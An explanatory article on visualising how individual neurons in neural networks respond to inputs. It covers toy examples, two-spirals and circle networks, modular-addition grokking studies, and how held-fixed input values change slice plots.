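# Visualising how individual neurons in a neural network respond to varied inputs

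## What a neuron's response is and what a plot of it shows

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the readings of a weather station, into an output such as a label or a forecast. It is made up of many small elements called neurons, or units, each of which outputs a single number, its activation, for each input to the network. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every activation exactly, but the numbers alone seldom make clear what a neuron responds to. One way to find out is to vary the input, record the activation each time and draw the results as a graph or a picture.

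A plot of a neuron's response is easy to draw but takes more care to interpret, because a network may have thousands of inputs and the plot can show only one or two of them.

### The artificial neuron

A neuron receives several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the products. It then adds a further number, the bias, which shifts the total up or down, and passes the total through a fixed rule, the activation function. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, bias b and activation function f, the activation a is:

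a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Two common activation functions are the sigmoid and the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any total z to a value between 0 and 1. Tzeng and Ma (2005), in *Opening the Black Box*, used it in their networks and described it as the most common choice for classification. Many later networks use ReLU, max(0, z), which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear activation function such as these, a network of any depth would reduce to one weighted sum plus a constant, and every graph of a neuron's activation against an input would be a straight line.

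Suppose that a toy network forecasts the demand for hired bicycles from three inputs: the temperature in tens of degrees Celsius, the day's rainfall in centimetres and the wind speed in tens of kilometres per hour. One of its neurons, A, has weights of 2, −1 and −0.5 on these inputs and a bias of −1. On a day at 20 °C with 1 cm of rain and a wind of 20 km/h, the inputs are 2, 1 and 2, and the total is:

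(2 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + (−0.5 × 2) − 1 = 1

With ReLU the activation is 1; with a sigmoid it would be about 0.73. If 3 cm of rain falls instead, the total drops to −1, for which ReLU gives 0 and the sigmoid about 0.27. ReLU would also give 0 for a total of −10, so totals slightly below zero and far below zero look the same in a plot of a ReLU neuron's output. Plotting the total before the activation function keeps that difference visible. Both options appear in *Observing Hidden Unit Activations*, a set of notes on analysing trained networks.

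Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the network's inputs, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output. The layers in between are called hidden layers. In a real network, training sets the weights. It starts from random values and changes them step by step to reduce the error between the network's outputs and the desired outputs on a set of examples, called the training data.

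### The response function

After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, so a neuron's activation in an ordinary layered network depends only on the network's input. The neuron's response function gives its activation for every possible input to the network. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of work on image classifiers, uses a(θ, x) for a neuron's activation, where θ stands for all the network's parameters and x for the input image. The response function is a(θ, x) with θ held constant and x allowed to vary.

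This differs from the way a neuron depends on the layer just below it. For example, we can add a second neuron, B, to the first layer of the bicycle network, with a weight of 1 on temperature, weights of 0 on rain and wind, and a bias of −2.5, so that B is active only above 25 °C. We can then add a neuron C to the second layer, with a weight of 1 on A, a weight of −4 on B, and no bias. All three neurons use ReLU, so C = ReLU(A − 4B), which as a function of A and B never falls when A rises and never rises when B rises. Temperature does not appear in this formula, but it affects C through both A and B. With rainfall at 1 cm and wind at 20 km/h, the activations are as follows.

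| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 °C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 25 °C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 30 °C | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 35 °C | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 °C | 5 | 1.5 | 0 |

C responds only to mild weather. A single ReLU neuron fed temperature directly could not do this, because its activation can only increase or only decrease as the temperature rises. The two layers together produce the peak, and seeing it requires varying the network's input and letting the change propagate through the network to C.

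The response function also covers inputs that no weather station would report. For example, C has an activation for a day at −5 °C with 3 cm of liquid rain. Such a day is an off-distribution input, meaning one that the network's training data would rarely or never contain. These inputs are often unusual combinations of values, and here each value is ordinary on its own but the pairing is strange. Tzeng and Ma describe a trained network as ready to process data similar to its training samples. Training does little to directly constrain what the network does with other inputs, so a point plotted for one of them correctly records the computation but may be a poor guide to the neuron's behaviour in use.

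### Making a line plot and a heat map

A response-function plot is a graph or heat map of a neuron's activation over one or two chosen inputs. Drawing one requires choosing which neuron to record, which inputs to vary, over what range and in what steps, and what to do with all the other inputs. The other inputs are usually held constant, at values called the held-fixed values. The plot then shows a slice, which is the part of the response function that appears when some inputs vary and the rest keep one set of held-fixed values.

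The table above already contains the data for a line plot of C. To draw it, we hold rainfall at 1 cm and wind at 20 km/h, then run the whole network at seven temperatures, from 10 °C to 40 °C in steps of 5 degrees, and record C each time. We then plot the seven points with temperature on the horizontal axis and activation on the vertical axis, and join them.

Even in this small case, the range and spacing of the inputs can change what the plot appears to show. C would seem to respond to warmth if the plot stopped at 25 °C, and to switch off with heat if it began there. Someone who tried only 15 °C and 35 °C would get zero both times, join the points with a flat line and conclude that temperature has no effect on C.

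A heat map varies two inputs. Lay out a grid with one input along each side, run the network once for every cell, and colour each cell according to the activation. With temperature and rainfall as the two inputs and wind still at 20 km/h, the grid for C has these values, and a program would paint the larger ones brighter:

| Rainfall | 10 °C | 15 °C | 20 °C | 25 °C | 30 °C | 35 °C | 40 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
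| 0 cm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 cm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heat map shows a bright wedge that narrows as rainfall increases. Its second row matches the line plot, and its last row shows what the line plot would have been with rainfall held at 3 cm. The difference between these rows is a first sign of how much the fixed values matter. Real heat maps use a finer grid and so need more runs. With 100 steps along each side, the network has to run 10,000 times, which is still quick for a small network.

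### Tuning curves in neuroscience

Neuroscientists drew plots of this kind for living nerve cells before anyone drew them for artificial ones. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, define a tuning curve as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against a relevant property of the stimulus. The curve is also called a "response function", for example in *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations*. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, trace the word "tuning" to a comparison with a radio, which picks out a station by its frequency. Their classic example comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who showed edges to a cat and found that the firing of many neurons in its primary visual cortex depended on the edge's position and angle. A bell-shaped curve fitted this dependence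 well.

Experimenters average a living neuron's response over repeated measurements because it fires differently each time the same stimulus is presented. An ordinary artificial neuron returns the same activation every time it is given the same input, so one measurement is enough.

Neighbouring stimuli are easiest to tell apart where a neuron's response curve is steep. The slope is zero at the peak, although people commonly take the stimulus there to be the one the neuron stands for. Butts and Goldman calculated how much an observer can learn about each stimulus from a model neuron's firing. When noise was low, the best-encoded angles lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak, near the steepest part of the curve. With four times as much noise, the best-encoded angle was at the peak. An artificial neuron without random noise is closer to the low-noise case, which is a reason to look at the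 slopes of its plot as well as the peak.

Even when a neuron's response has a clean peak, its activation can be ambiguous. Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that a neuron may respond equally to two edges whose angles are equally far on either side of its preferred angle, and that it may take several neurons to tell them apart. Neuron C's response is ambiguous too, since an activation of 1 could mean 20 °C or 30 °C with the same light rain, or 25 °C with heavier rain. Kriegeskorte and Wei regard the tuning curve as a useful first description of what a neuron encodes, but they warn that treating it as the mechanism of the computation draws attention away from the stimulus's context and the rest of the network.

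### Plotting weights and plotting responses

*Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1992) is an early survey of methods for visualising artificial networks. Craven and Shavlik reviewed ways of turning a network's parameters into pictures because people find it hard to follow what a network has learned from a large number of real values. The methods include response-function plots, as well as Hinton diagrams, bond diagrams and hyperplane diagrams, which show something other than a neuron's response.

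A Hinton diagram draws each weight as a square whose area gives the weight's size and whose colour gives its sign. A bond diagram shows the weights on a drawing of the network. In Wejchert and Tesauro's version, in *Neural Network Visualization*, each neuron is a circle with triangles pointing towards the neurons it connects to, and longer triangles mean larger weights. According to *Representing the Input Space at the Hidden Units*, a hyperplane diagram marks the boundary in input space where a neuron's weighted sum plus bias equals zero, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. For neuron A, with the wind at 20 km/h, the line passes through 10 °C with no rain and 20 °C with 2 cm of rain. The line shows on which days A is active, but not how strongly.

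Hinton and bond diagrams have the advantage of showing every weight without requiring anyone to choose fixed values for the other inputs. But a weight is a poor measure of an input's effect, and Tzeng and Ma give two reasons. A large weight into a hidden neuron may be followed by a small weight in the next layer, which cancels its effect. And an input with small values needs larger weights to have the same influence as an input with large values. If the bicycle network took its temperatures in single degrees, the weight of 2 in neuron A would become 0.2, but no activation would change.

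An input's influence can also vary from case to case while the weights stay the same, so a diagram of the weights alone can't show this variation. Tzeng and Ma combined the weights with the data in a network that picked out brain tissue in a head scan. For a point at the lower left of one slice, the main factors were position and brightness. For a point inside the brain, nearly every input mattered except the gradient magnitude, a measure of how sharply the brightness changes.

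One screen can show both a network's weights and its neurons' responses. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes TensorFlow Playground, a teaching tool that runs in a web browser. The tool draws the weights as curves between the neurons, thicker for larger weights and coloured by sign. Inside each neuron's box, it draws a heat map of that neuron's response to two inputs, each running from −1 to 1. There is no third independent input, so the heat map doesn't require holding any other input fixed. A user can see simple stripes in the first layer combine into curved regions in later layers, which the weight curves would not show. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a later survey by Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), also lists learned parameters and individual computational units as separate things to visualise.

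A single heat map can cover a neuron's whole response, within the chosen range, only when the network has no more than two independent inputs. *Learning to Tell Two Spirals Apart* (Lang and Witbrock, 1988) uses a task of this size, in which a network has to distinguish two intertwined spirals. A network for photographs may take more than a hundred thousand numbers as input. For networks this large, researchers draw slices from real data points and average them, show the network artificial stimuli such as lines at known angles, record activations on ordinary text and images, or search by computer for the input that excites a neuron most. To learn how the rest of the network uses a neuron's activation, they remove the neuron and measure the change in the output. They also compare single neurons, some of which respond to several apparently unrelated things, with weighted combinations of many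 neurons.

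## Networks small enough to plot every input

In a network with only two inputs, a heat map shows a neuron's whole response function within the chosen range. If a network accepts only a limited list of inputs, a plot can show the neuron's response to every one. Readers can use either plot to check a claim about a neuron against all the responses it covers.

### Two spirals

Alexis Wieland of the MITRE Corporation proposed the two-spirals task on a mailing list in the 1980s. Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon University maintained a description of the task, *Two Spirals*, which includes Wieland's code. The code places 97 points on each of two spirals, 194 in all, and the network must output 1 for points on one spiral and 0 for points on the other.

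The two spirals each start 6.5 units from the centre and wind inwards three times, moving 2 units closer with every turn. Each runs halfway between the other's coils. On the upper half of the vertical axis, the training points therefore lie at distances of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 6.5, with alternating labels. A network that classifies all seven correctly must switch its answer six times along that line. Lang and Witbrock called the task easy to visualise but hard for a network to learn.

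*Two Spirals* describes a network with three hidden layers of five units each, in which every unit takes input from all earlier layers. The network has 138 weights and biases: 15 in the first hidden layer, 40 in the second, 65 in the third and 18 at the output. The paper reports that standard training took an average of about 20,000 passes through the data.

Fahlman describes tasks like this one as interesting because their inputs are points on a plane, so anyone can display the two-dimensional "receptive field" of any unit in the network. In neuroscience, a receptive field is the part of a scene that affects a nerve cell. Here it means a map of the unit's activation over the plane.

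The Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator (SNNS), an early program for building and training networks, has a projection panel that draws these maps. The user chooses two input units and a range of values for each as the axes, then a third unit whose output sets the colour. For the two-spirals task, both axes run from −6.5 to 6.5. If the third unit is the network's output, the panel shows the network's answer across the whole square, including the gaps between the 194 labelled training points. If it is a hidden unit, the panel shows where in the square that unit is active. The panel also works for networks with more than two inputs, but the picture then shows only a slice of the input space.

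### From straight ramps to curved regions

Every first-layer ReLU neuron produces the same kind of map. For inputs x and y, its total, w₁x + w₂y + b, is zero along the line that a hyperplane diagram marks. The activation is 0 on one side of this line and rises on the other in proportion to the distance from it, at a rate of √(w₁² + w₂²).

For example, a neuron with weights of 3 and 4 and a bias of −5 has its line at 3x + 4y = 5, one unit from the origin. The map looks like a flat floor that meets a ramp along this line, and on the ramp the activation rises by 5 for every unit of distance from the line. Different weights and biases can turn or shift the line or make the ramp steeper, but the line is always straight. A first-layer sigmoid neuron has a smooth step instead of a ramp, and its contours are also straight and parallel.

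A neuron in the second layer can add and subtract ramps. Suppose that four first-layer neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). Their activations add up to |x| + |y|, the distance from the origin measured along the two axes. A second-layer ReLU neuron with a weight of −1 on each of them and a bias of 1 then has the activation:

ReLU(1 − |x| − |y|)

Its map is a pyramid with a diamond-shaped base. The activation is 1 at the origin and falls to 0 at the edges of the diamond, whose corners lie on the axes, one unit from the origin. Adding four more ramps of the same steepness that rise along the diagonals turns the diamond into a smaller regular octagon. Every further pair of opposite ramps adds two corners, so with enough of them the region looks round. Its edge still consists of straight pieces, as does every contour line in a network built only from ReLU neurons and weighted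 sums.

A third layer makes more complicated shapes possible, which is easiest to see with neurons that output only 0 or 1. A first-layer neuron marks one side of a line. A second-layer neuron can mark the overlap of several such half-planes, which is a polygon without dents, and a third-layer neuron can mark the combined area of several such polygons. A chain of these polygons can follow the arm of a spiral, which a single one could not do.

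Fahlman and Lebiere took this layering to an extreme in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* (1990). Their method starts with no hidden units and adds them one at a time, with each new unit usually forming its own layer above the earlier ones. They described the resulting units as powerful high-order feature detectors. The method solved the two-spirals task in all 100 trials, using 12 to 19 hidden units.

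### A circle and twenty neurons

In 2022, Donald Hobson trained a simpler network to tell whether a point lies inside or outside a circle. It has two inputs, one hidden layer of 20 ReLU neurons, and two outputs that give the probabilities of "inside" and "outside". He trained it on 1,000 random points from a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. A map of the trained network's output follows the circle closely.

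The circle is larger than Hobson intended. A comment in his code gives its radius as √(2/π), about 0.80, so that it would cover half of the square. But the code compares √(2/π) with the squared distance from the centre, so the actual radius is about 0.89 and the circle covers about 63% of the square.

Hobson also drew a map for each hidden neuron, but these maps do not show activation. They show how the neuron affects the loss, which measures the network's error. At each point the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Hobson multiplied each neuron's activation by a switch, m, equal to 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. He then coloured each point by the gradient of the loss with respect to m, which is the rate at which the loss there would change if m rose slightly. For a network with two outputs, this rate is:

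−(1 − p) × a × d

Here a is the neuron's activation, and d is its weight to the correct output minus its weight to the wrong one. A negative value means the neuron helps at that point.

The factor 1 − p makes these maps look very different from activation maps. If a neuron detects points beyond the right-hand edge of the circle, its activation keeps rising towards the edge of the square. But the network's predictions are already confident far from the circle, so 1 − p is close to 0 and the gradient map is nearly blank there. The strong colours appear in a ring around the circle, where the predictions are uncertain. Someone who mistook the gradient map for an activation map would wrongly conclude that the neuron was active only near the boundary.

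The maps show two groups of neurons. Neurons 0, 9, 10 and 19 act as a bias, pushing the network towards "inside" wherever the point is. This helps for points inside the circle but works against the correct answer just outside it. Each of the other 16 neurons pushes points beyond its crease towards "outside". As with the octagon, straight cuts from many directions leave a rounded region in the middle.

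Hobson then switched neurons off and measured the average loss. For the random removals, he gave each neuron a fixed chance of staying on and repeated the draw 1,000 times.

| Neurons left on | Loss |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.117 |
| All except neuron 14 | 0.119 |
| Each with a 75% chance | 0.584 (mean) |
| Each with a 50% chance | 0.878 (mean) |
| Each with a 25% chance | 1.028 (mean) |

A network that gave "inside" a probability of 63% at every point would have a loss of about 0.66. With half of its neurons missing, the circle network has a higher average loss than that, because the remaining neurons often produce confident wrong answers. The loss depends heavily on which neurons are missing. Hobson found that if one set of neurons does well on its own, the remaining neurons tend to do well on their own too. He suspected that a set does well when its cuts are balanced between the top, bottom,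 left and right of the circle, which leaves the other neurons' cuts balanced as well.

Neuron 14's activation map could not have shown that the network works almost as well without that neuron, because this depends on what the other 19 neurons do. One way to test this is ablation, which means removing a neuron.

### Every pair in modular addition

A map of the plane samples a continuous range of inputs only at grid points, but a grid for modular addition can include every input. Modular addition works like a clock face. The count returns to 0 when it reaches a fixed number p, the modulus, so with a modulus of 12, 7 + 8 = 3. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and has to output their sum modulo p. It receives them as separate symbols rather than quantities, so there is no input between 3 and 4. There are therefore only p² possible inputs, and a grid with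 one cell for each pair shows the neuron's entire response function.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a modulus of 113, which gives 12,769 pairs. They wanted to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later gets the other cases right. Their main network was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with a single layer and 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 30% of the pairs but could record its neurons on all of them.

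The grid for neuron 0 had a frequency of 42, meaning that its pattern went through 42 full cycles as either number ran once around the clock. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), waves of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To check this description, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of all 433 neurons with the fitted waves. The loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change.

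A clock with six numbers is small enough to print. Suppose that a neuron's total before the ReLU is cos(2πa/6) + cos(2πb/6), a wave of frequency 1 in each number. Its complete grid of activations is:

| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| a = 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
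| a = 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bright cells in the four corners form one patch, because 5 is next to 0 on the clock. At a higher frequency, this patch would repeat across the grid.

Later work confirmed the waves and revised their form. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and simpler layered networks, with one to four layers, on addition with many moduli. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's total was a wave in a plus a wave in b of the same frequency, as in the six-number example. Some neurons in narrow networks also had a weaker second frequency. In transformers with more layers, describing some of the later neurons also required waves in the sum a + b.

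Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, had fitted products of waves, such as cos(2πka/p) × cos(2πkb/p), where k is the frequency. The two groups' fits differ partly because McCracken and colleagues fitted the total before the ReLU, while Nanda and colleagues fitted the activation after it. In the six-number example, the total is a simple sum of a term for a and a term for b. In such a sum, the cells (0, 0) and (2, 2) add up to the same number as the cells (0, 2) and (2, 0). After the ReLU turns the negative totals into 0, the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 1. The ReLU therefore creates a joint effect of a and b that a fit to the activations has to include.

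The example also shows that one neuron cannot identify the sum. The pairs (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 4) all sum to 0 on the six-number clock, but the activations are 2, 1 and 0. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explained how a network can still get every answer right. They used a modulus of 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, each of which settled on one of the 11 possible frequencies. For the mathematics, they replaced the ReLU with squaring. With ω = 2πk/p for a neuron of frequency k, and φ for the starting point, or phase, of its wave, the neuron's contribution to the score for a candidate answer c is proportional to:

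cos²(ω(a − b)/2) × [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the square brackets is largest when c is the correct sum. The other two are noise that depends on the neuron's phase. The neurons of each frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so the noise terms cancel when the network adds up the neurons' contributions. He and colleagues compare this process to a majority vote. The factor in front of the brackets does not cancel and leaves false peaks at 2a and 2b, but these are half as high as the peak at the correct sum, so the network still outputs the correct answer.

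He and colleagues also swapped the activation function after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced ReLU with absolute value or squaring, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, when they left each neuron's summed input unchanged or cubed it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network built by hand from one-frequency neurons with random phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

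Complete grids for individual neurons leave some questions about these networks open. Zhong and colleagues had argued that different transformers solve the task with one of two circuits, the "Clock" and the "Pizza". Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied the same trained networks, with a modulus of 59, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They drew each neuron's grid, rearranged the rows and columns so that neurons of different frequencies could be compared, and added up the grids of all the neurons that shared a frequency. In both kinds of transformer, the summed activation was strongest where a and b were close together, a pattern that was supposed to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock. From this evidence about groups of neurons, they concluded that both transformers use the same method and that the Clock does not arise in practice.

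The number of frequencies a network uses depends on how it is trained. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested networks with a modulus of 31, which allows 15 frequencies, by keeping only the strongest frequencies in the input weights. Networks trained in the standard way needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their test accuracy, while networks trained with an alternative rule called DFC needed 9.3.

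Training does not always produce a wave. He and colleagues found that the frequencies inside each neuron compete during training, and that the one that comes to dominate tends to start out strong, with well-matched phases in the neuron's input and output weights. But Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that for every prime modulus of 5 or more, a ReLU neuron trained alone can end up without a dominant frequency. From some starting weights, the neuron becomes permanently inactive, and its grid is blank. From others, according to an appendix that the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana revised, it stays active for a single pair of numbers, and its grid has one lit cell. A lone neuron cannot solve the task, so the proof doesn't contradict the findings for whole networks, but it does mean that researchers need to check each network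 for neat waves rather than assume them.

### Why complete plots do not scale

A complete grid can support a statement such as "this neuron is never active when a is 3", because it covers every possible input. It also includes the inputs left out of training, so it would show if a pattern held only for the training examples. A slice of a larger network's response function has neither advantage.

The method stops working with only a few more inputs. *Representing the Input Space at the Hidden Units* handles a third input by turning the map into a cube and showing coloured slices through it. In modular addition with three numbers and a modulus of 113, each neuron's grid would have more than 1.4 million cells, and every further number would multiply the count by 113. A computer could still fill in the three-number grid, but a person could not take it in as one picture. For a photograph with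 many thousands of pixel values, even a computer could not fill in the grid.

The number of neurons is a separate obstacle, since few people would study 512 grids by eye. Researchers therefore summarise each grid by its main frequency, which works because modular addition has a simple mathematical structure they could look for. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took considerable manual effort on a small network with a single task, and that larger models would require automated methods.

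Two-number grids can also be useful in a much larger network if its other inputs stay fixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) contains heat maps for neurons in a language model, with the two numbers in an addition prompt as the axes. The colours show attribution, an estimate of how much the neuron contributed to the model's answer, rather than activation. One neuron strongly promotes odd sums when its value is positive, and another, in the final layer, counts against the answer when the sum is not divisible by 5. These maps look like the grids from modular addition, but they cover only one type of prompt, and the same neurons also respond to all the other text the model processes.

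## How held-fixed values change the plot

In the bicycle network, the plot of neuron C against temperature has a peak when rainfall is held at 1 cm but is flat when rainfall is held at 3 cm. In the second layer and above, changing the held-fixed values can also turn a rising curve into a falling one.

### The formula for a slice

A slice plots a neuron's activation a(x₁, h) against one input, x₁, while h, the list of values given to all the other inputs, stays constant. *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) defines such a curve for any predictive model, taking h from one real observation and drawing the curve from the smallest to the largest observed value of x₁. The example in Nengo's *tuning curves*, a guide to software for simulating neurons, sets the other inputs to zero. Each choice of h can give a different curve, and the plot's axes do not show which values the author chose.

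For a neuron in the first layer, the slice has a simple form:

a = f(w₁x₁ + c), where c = b + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The held inputs affect the slice only through the number c. If f is ReLU and w₁ is positive, the activation is zero up to x₁ = −c/w₁ and then rises with slope w₁. Changing the held inputs moves this threshold but doesn't change the slope beyond it.

The table shows how the activation of a two-input neuron, max(0, 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 2), varies with x₁ when x₂ is held at each of four values.

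| x₂ | Slice | Response starts at | x₁ = −2 | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | max(0, 2x₁ − 5) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | max(0, 2x₁ − 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | max(0, 2x₁ + 1) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | max(0, 2x₁ + 7) | −3.5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

A slice can be misleading when the neuron's threshold lies outside the plotted range. On a plot from −2 to 2, the slice for x₂ = −1 is flat, so the neuron wrongly appears not to respond to x₁. The slice for x₂ = 3 is a straight line, so the neuron wrongly appears to have no threshold. Plotting the total before the ReLU would correct the first impression, because 2x₁ − 5 rises from −9 to −1 over the same range.

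Since only c matters, very different held-fixed values can give the same slice. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, describe this geometrically for neurons that take images of 256 pixels. If a neuron applies ReLU or a sigmoid to a weighted sum, its activation is constant across a flat surface with 255 dimensions. In the two-input example, raising x₁ by 3 while lowering x₂ by 2 leaves the weighted sum unchanged. A plot along that direction would be flat, even though the neuron depends on both inputs.

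The threshold rule does not hold for every network design. Paiton and colleagues also studied networks whose neurons inhibit one another within a layer, and in those networks the surfaces of equal activation are curved. The rule also fails for gated neurons, which multiply two quantities computed from the same input.

### When the slope itself changes

Two first-layer neurons are enough to build a second-layer neuron whose slices slope in opposite directions. Suppose the first computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the second computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At most one of them is active at a time, and their sum is |x₁ − x₂|, the distance between the two inputs. A second-layer ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 on each and no bias outputs this sum.

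| x₂ | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = −0.5 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 0.5 | x₁ = 1 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Rises |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | V-shaped |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Falls |

Depending on the slice, the neuron can appear to increase with x₁, decrease with x₁, or be lowest when x₁ is near zero. None of these descriptions holds in general. The neuron measures how far apart the inputs are, which no single row of the table shows.

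The reversal happens because the held-fixed values switch first-layer neurons on and off, which changes the slope even though the weights stay the same. Suppose that a second-layer neuron has a weight vⱼ on first-layer neuron j, which has a weight wⱼ on x₁. While the second-layer neuron is active, its slope in x₁ is the sum of the products vⱼwⱼ over the active first-layer neurons. In this example the products are 1 and −1, and the value of x₂ determines which neuron is on. In the bicycle network, neuron C has a slope of 2 while only A is active, and of 2 − 4 = −2 once B is also active.

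Held-fixed values can also change the plot in models that are not neural networks. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) generated 1,000 data points from a formula in which the response has a slope in X₂ of −5 when X₃ is negative and +5 otherwise. They then fitted a model made of decision trees to the data. When X₂ was varied with the other inputs held fixed, the model's predictions formed roughly straight lines, some rising and some falling, while the average of these lines was nearly flat.

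### Parallel slices and interaction

Slices taken at different held-fixed values sometimes agree. They are parallel, meaning that they have the same shape and differ only in height, if and only if the response is a sum of two separate terms:

a(x₁, h) = g(x₁) + k(h)

Goldstein and colleagues give one half of the proof. If the response has the form g(x₁) + k(h), the difference between the slices at h and h′ is k(h) − k(h′), which does not contain x₁, so the slices are parallel. Conversely, if all the slices are parallel, the slice at any h differs from the slice at a fixed reference set of values, r, by a constant k(h) that depends only on h. The response is therefore g(x₁) + k(h), where g(x₁) is the slice at r.

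An interaction is a departure from this pattern, where the effect of one input on the activation depends on the value of another. Four activations are enough to detect an interaction. For max(0, 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 2), raising x₁ from −2 to 2 adds 5 to the activation when x₂ is 1 and nothing when x₂ is −1, so x₁ and x₂ interact. The total before the ReLU has no interaction, because the same step adds 8 whatever the value of x₂. An interaction can be confined to part of the range. If both inputs stay between 1 and 2, the neuron is always active, so its activation equals the total and the slices are parallel.

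Differences in height can hide differences in shape when several slices share a plot. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, therefore subtract from each slice its value at the centre of the input's range. Parallel slices then lie on top of one another. For |x₁ − x₂|, subtracting the value at x₁ = 0 turns the slices at x₂ = −1 and x₂ = 1 into the lines x₁ and −x₁, which cross. The subtraction removes nothing of interest because, as *REPID* (2022) shows, terms that do not involve the varied input only add a constant to the slice.

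*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) uses an example function with both kinds of held input, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂. The slope in x₁ is 1 + x₂, so changing x₂ tilts the line, while changing x₃ only raises or lowers it. As x₂ goes from −1 to 1, the slope goes from 0 to 2. At x₂ = −1 the slice is flat because the x₁ and x₁x₂ terms cancel, and plotting a wider range of x₁ would not reveal either effect.

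Morales and Sheppard (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Neural Network-Generated Response Curves*, tested whether a computer search could tell these cases apart. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on 10,000 samples from the formula:

y = sigmoid(10x₁ − 5 + x₂) × x₃²x₄ + 10x₅

They varied x₁ from 0 to 1 and plotted the network's output. Each of the other inputs affects the curve in its own way.

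| Held input | Range | Effect on the curve over x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ | −3 to 3 | Moves the steepest point from x₁ = 0.8 to x₁ = 0.2 |
| x₃ | 1 to 2 | Multiplies the height by up to 4 |
| x₄ | 1 to 2 | Multiplies the height by up to 2 |
| x₅ | 0 to 2 | Raises the whole curve by up to 20 |

Morales and Sheppard describe the effect of x₂ as a horizontal stretch, but adding a number inside the sigmoid shifts the curve without stretching it. They searched for the smallest change to the held inputs that would alter the curve's shape by a set amount. The search changed x₃ most often and x₅ almost never, as the formula predicts. Yet x₅ has the largest effect on the output's level, so an input can strongly affect the activation without changing the shape of a slice.

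They then trained networks to predict the yield of two winter wheat fields and plotted yield against nitrogen fertiliser. In the steep field, the curve's shape depended most on the direction the ground faced. In the flatter field, it depended most on the topographic position index, which is related to the ruggedness of the terrain. The shape matters to farmers, who use the curve's slope to find the point beyond which more fertiliser no longer pays. However, the true curves are unknown, so these findings about the networks may not hold for the fields themselves.

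### How little one plot covers

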